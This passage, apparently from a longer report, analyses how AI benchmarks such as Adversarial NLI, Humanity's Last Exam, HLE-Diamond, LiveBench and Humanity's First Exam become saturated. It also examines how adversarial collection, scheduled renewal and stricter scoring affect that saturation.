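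The number of questions and the benchmark's age were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of questions comes partly from how the index is calculated. In the worked example, the same scores give an index of 0.71 or 0.34 depending only on the length of the test, so larger benchmarks would tend to look less saturated even if their questions were no better. A longer test does measure small differences more precisely, but the correlation isn't independent evidence of that.

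The effect of age is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The sample may understate the effect because it leaves out tests that developers gave up on early. A benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard to qualify, and most also had to appear in at least five developers' reports. The saturation rate among the newest benchmarks is probably more striking than the age trend, since more than two in five had already lost much of their ability to separate the best models.

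Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to detect anything but a very large benefit. The finding is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help at all.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation so far, but most of them are recent, and the researchers don't draw a conclusion about them.

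They write that benchmarks with adversarial or regularly updated data, such as Dynabench, resist saturation better. This is an opinion about design, and their data don't test it. Dynabench is not among the 60 benchmarks in their sample. They also name BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, in the same passage, but they had excluded it for lack of leaderboard data. The sample did contain several datasets whose makers used a model to select or reject questions, including Adversarial NLI, DROP, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing these with the rest would have been a start, but the team did not record whether benchmarks were built adversarially.

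### What a loop can and can't escape

Meta AI's claim was about the process of collecting repeated rounds of data. In its launch post, it assumed that each round's data would become too easy, and it planned to start a new round when new models caught "most or all of the examples that fooled previous models". Each round is a fixed test, so it becomes less useful as models improve, like any other fixed test. The process avoids saturation only as long as somebody can keep running new rounds.

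Collecting new model errors gets harder as models improve. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, unaided writers needed 81 minutes per confirmed error. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 errors would take 1,350 hours of writing, before any verification.

Meta AI's alternative was to drop the fixed test and measure how often people can fool each model. This measure has no fixed set of answers for models to get right, but the rate can't fall below zero, and differences between rates near zero take many attempts to detect. If writers fool one model 20% of the time and another 10%, about 100 attempts on each are enough to make the gap two standard errors wide. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the second model is still fooled half as often, but reaching two standard errors takes nearly 1,200 attempts on each.

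Shirali and colleagues proved that, in theory, a loop can also stall with perfect writers, because the models may keep sharing a few errors. Neither problem seems to have ended collection on Dynabench. People can still find errors in much newer models, as the linguists who wrote M-GATE did in 2026. But each new round depended on someone paying for it, and MLCommons was still looking for sustainable funding in 2025.

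### Adversarial NLI falls out of use

Adversarial NLI is the best available test of how a finished set of rounds ages. At Dynabench's launch, Meta AI reported that GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. The questions had not been written to fool GPT-3, so they were difficult for at least one model very different from the targets. But GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt, whereas the RoBERTa models that did better had been trained on the data.

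Later language models did much better without such training. Google's PaLM 2 scored 73.1%, 63.4% and 67.1% on the three rounds with one example in the prompt, according to Google's 2023 technical report. The highest achievable score is probably well above 90%, since the linguist who reviewed the development sets disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels. So Adversarial NLI could still measure progress three and a half years after its release, far longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE lasted.

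Models have improved since then, and today's best would very likely score higher, but no published score for a 2026 model is known. Akhtar and colleagues list the dataset among their 60 but don't give its index. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the methods of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers nine current tests in its main index and 14 retired ones. None is Adversarial NLI or another entailment test. The current tests mostly involve work such as changing software, automating office tasks and running scientific analyses.

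Developers seem to have lost interest in Adversarial NLI before anyone showed that models had solved it. They stopped treating entailment between two short texts as an interesting ability to measure. Better questions wouldn't have prevented that, and new rounds of the same task might not have either.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest recent benchmark of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Its makers, like Dynabench's founders, complained that existing benchmarks had become too easy for models. Their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), notes that models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the makers meant the test to be "the last academic exam of its kind for AI".

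Humanity's Last Exam replaced crowdworkers with specialists. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the current version, whereas an Adversarial NLI example had cost about $1.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it. If the question had a short exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, because it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and nearly one in five passed this test. Experts then helped improve those questions, and the organizers or trained reviewers gave final approval. The exam is a single, very large round of adversarial collection,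 in the sense that contributors wrote against a fixed set of models and the organizers didn't then train a new target model for them to write against.

The filter guaranteed low scores at first. Scale AI announced that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and the best model in Phan and colleagues' paper scored 8% on the full set. Some of the tested models had also been used to filter the questions, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is partly by design. The first few points of progress on such a test are therefore weak evidence of greater ability.

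The scores soon rose. Akhtar and colleagues' figures are consistent with a best score of about 38% at the time of their study, when the exam was the least saturated of their five cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is the highest known score.

The rise from 8% to 74.2% in 22 months overstates the change in what models know, because the first score was without tools and the second was with them. According to Scale Labs, the exam's makers tried to limit the benefit of searching by using search-enabled models to identify questions with answers that were easy to find online. They removed those questions and replaced some from a backup pool. The audit used GPT-4o with search and Perplexity's Sonar, though, and a 2026 agent can search far more thoroughly. Still, the best models now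 do nearly as well without tools on a refined version of the exam, so most of the improvement is real.

Wrong answer keys put the highest achievable score well below 100%. Phan and colleagues report that experts who worked through samples of the questions in the makers' own audits disagreed with the recorded answer about 15% of the time. If all those recorded answers were wrong and a model never matched them, the highest possible score would be about 85%, and a model that scored 74.2% would be answering nearly 88% of the correctly keyed questions right. The real ceiling may be higher, because experts sometimes disagree with a correct key. But Zhai and colleagues' later audit left 689 questions unresolved, which gives little reason to think that a better model could gain all of the remaining 26 points.

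### A smaller, cleaner exam

In October 2026, nine months after the *Nature* publication, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the original exam from its main index and adopted HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same makers. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer them without tools.

| Model | All questions | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
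| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. The eight-point gap between first and third means Akhtar and colleagues' index is at most 0.64, whatever the fifth-best model scored, so HLE-Diamond can still separate the leaders. But the two best models are tied on reasoning, and the difference between them comes entirely from the knowledge questions. At the top, the test now largely measures how many specialized facts a model has learned, which is legitimate to measure but narrower than the expert-level reasoning the exam is best known for.

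HLE-Diamond also started with much less room for improvement than the original exam, since initial scores were 68% on HLE-Diamond and 8% on the original. Cleaning up a benchmark makes its scores more trustworthy and may raise the highest achievable score, but HLE-Diamond still uses questions that experts wrote to defeat the models of 2024. Only new questions could make it harder for current models.

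### Renewal on a schedule

Another way to keep a test useful is to replace its questions regularly, whether or not models have started to get them right. LiveBench adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training. Both rely on people to keep producing new material for other purposes, which is much cheaper than commissioning questions from experts.

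Replacing the questions regularly protects against a model having memorized the answers, but it doesn't make the questions harder. If next month's contest problems are about as difficult as last month's, a model that solved 90% of the old ones will solve about 90% of the new ones. That probably explains why both benchmarks had high saturation indices in Akhtar and colleagues' study despite their fresh questions. LiveBench's leading models were too close to separate by any method, even though they scored only 79%.

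Adversarial renewal makes the questions harder, but it also distorts the ranking and produces more wrong answer keys. A test renewed on a schedule avoids both problems because it doesn't use a model to select questions. LiveCodeBench-Plus combines the two methods. Machine-written tests also age, and newer models soon beat older ones on AutoSciBench, but a machine can write replacements on demand.

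Artificial Analysis renews its index by reviewing the whole set of tests. It launched version 4 in January 2026 and planned to hold further changes until version 5, but it made some of them early, in September, because models were improving so quickly. It then removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, as saturated. The scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for that test, from 87.7% for the best model to 82.9% for the fifth, already gave it a saturation index of about 0.8. Version 5 followed in October, with 60% of the weight on tests that have private questions or answers.

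Two of Artificial Analysis's October changes show the effect of small revisions to a benchmark. In AA-Omniscience, its own test of knowledge and of how often models invent answers, the company removed saturated and public questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the test's combined index fell by only two points on average. The company also adopted a harder version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, dropping the 30 of its 70 questions that seven leading models had all solved in each of five attempts.

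On the remaining 40 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both still solve the 30 easy ones, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. The gap would be 11 points on the hard subset and about 6 on the full set, but both reflect the same four or five questions. Dropping questions that every model gets right makes the percentage gap larger without adding any information.

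Discarding only questions that all seven models solved has one advantage over ordinary adversarial filtering against a single model, which can change how the models rank. Here the ranking can't change, because each model loses the same number of correct answers.

### Starting again with easy questions

Google DeepMind has gone back to questions that ordinary people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November, presents a benchmark of 544 prompts. Kelly and colleagues chose initial prompts that were simple and relatable, and that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

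This benchmark was close to saturated on ordinary scoring when it was released. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, which gives a saturation index of about 0.85. Kelly and colleagues therefore emphasize a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed four times out of four within a family. On that score, the same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, which lowers the index to about 0.48.

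Much of that drop follows arithmetically from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with a 98% chance of answering each prompt correctly, independently of the others, will get all four prompts in a family right 92% of the time. At 96%, it will do so 85% of the time. The stricter score mainly magnifies small differences in error rates. Users may still care about those differences, since someone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time. But the stricter rule only delays saturation. Once models reach 99.5% on single prompts, they will get about 98% of the families right, and the benchmark will need harder questions.

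Google DeepMind is already asking the public for tasks that leading models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark came with a three-week contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find such tasks. Dynabench launched with a similar invitation six years earlier.
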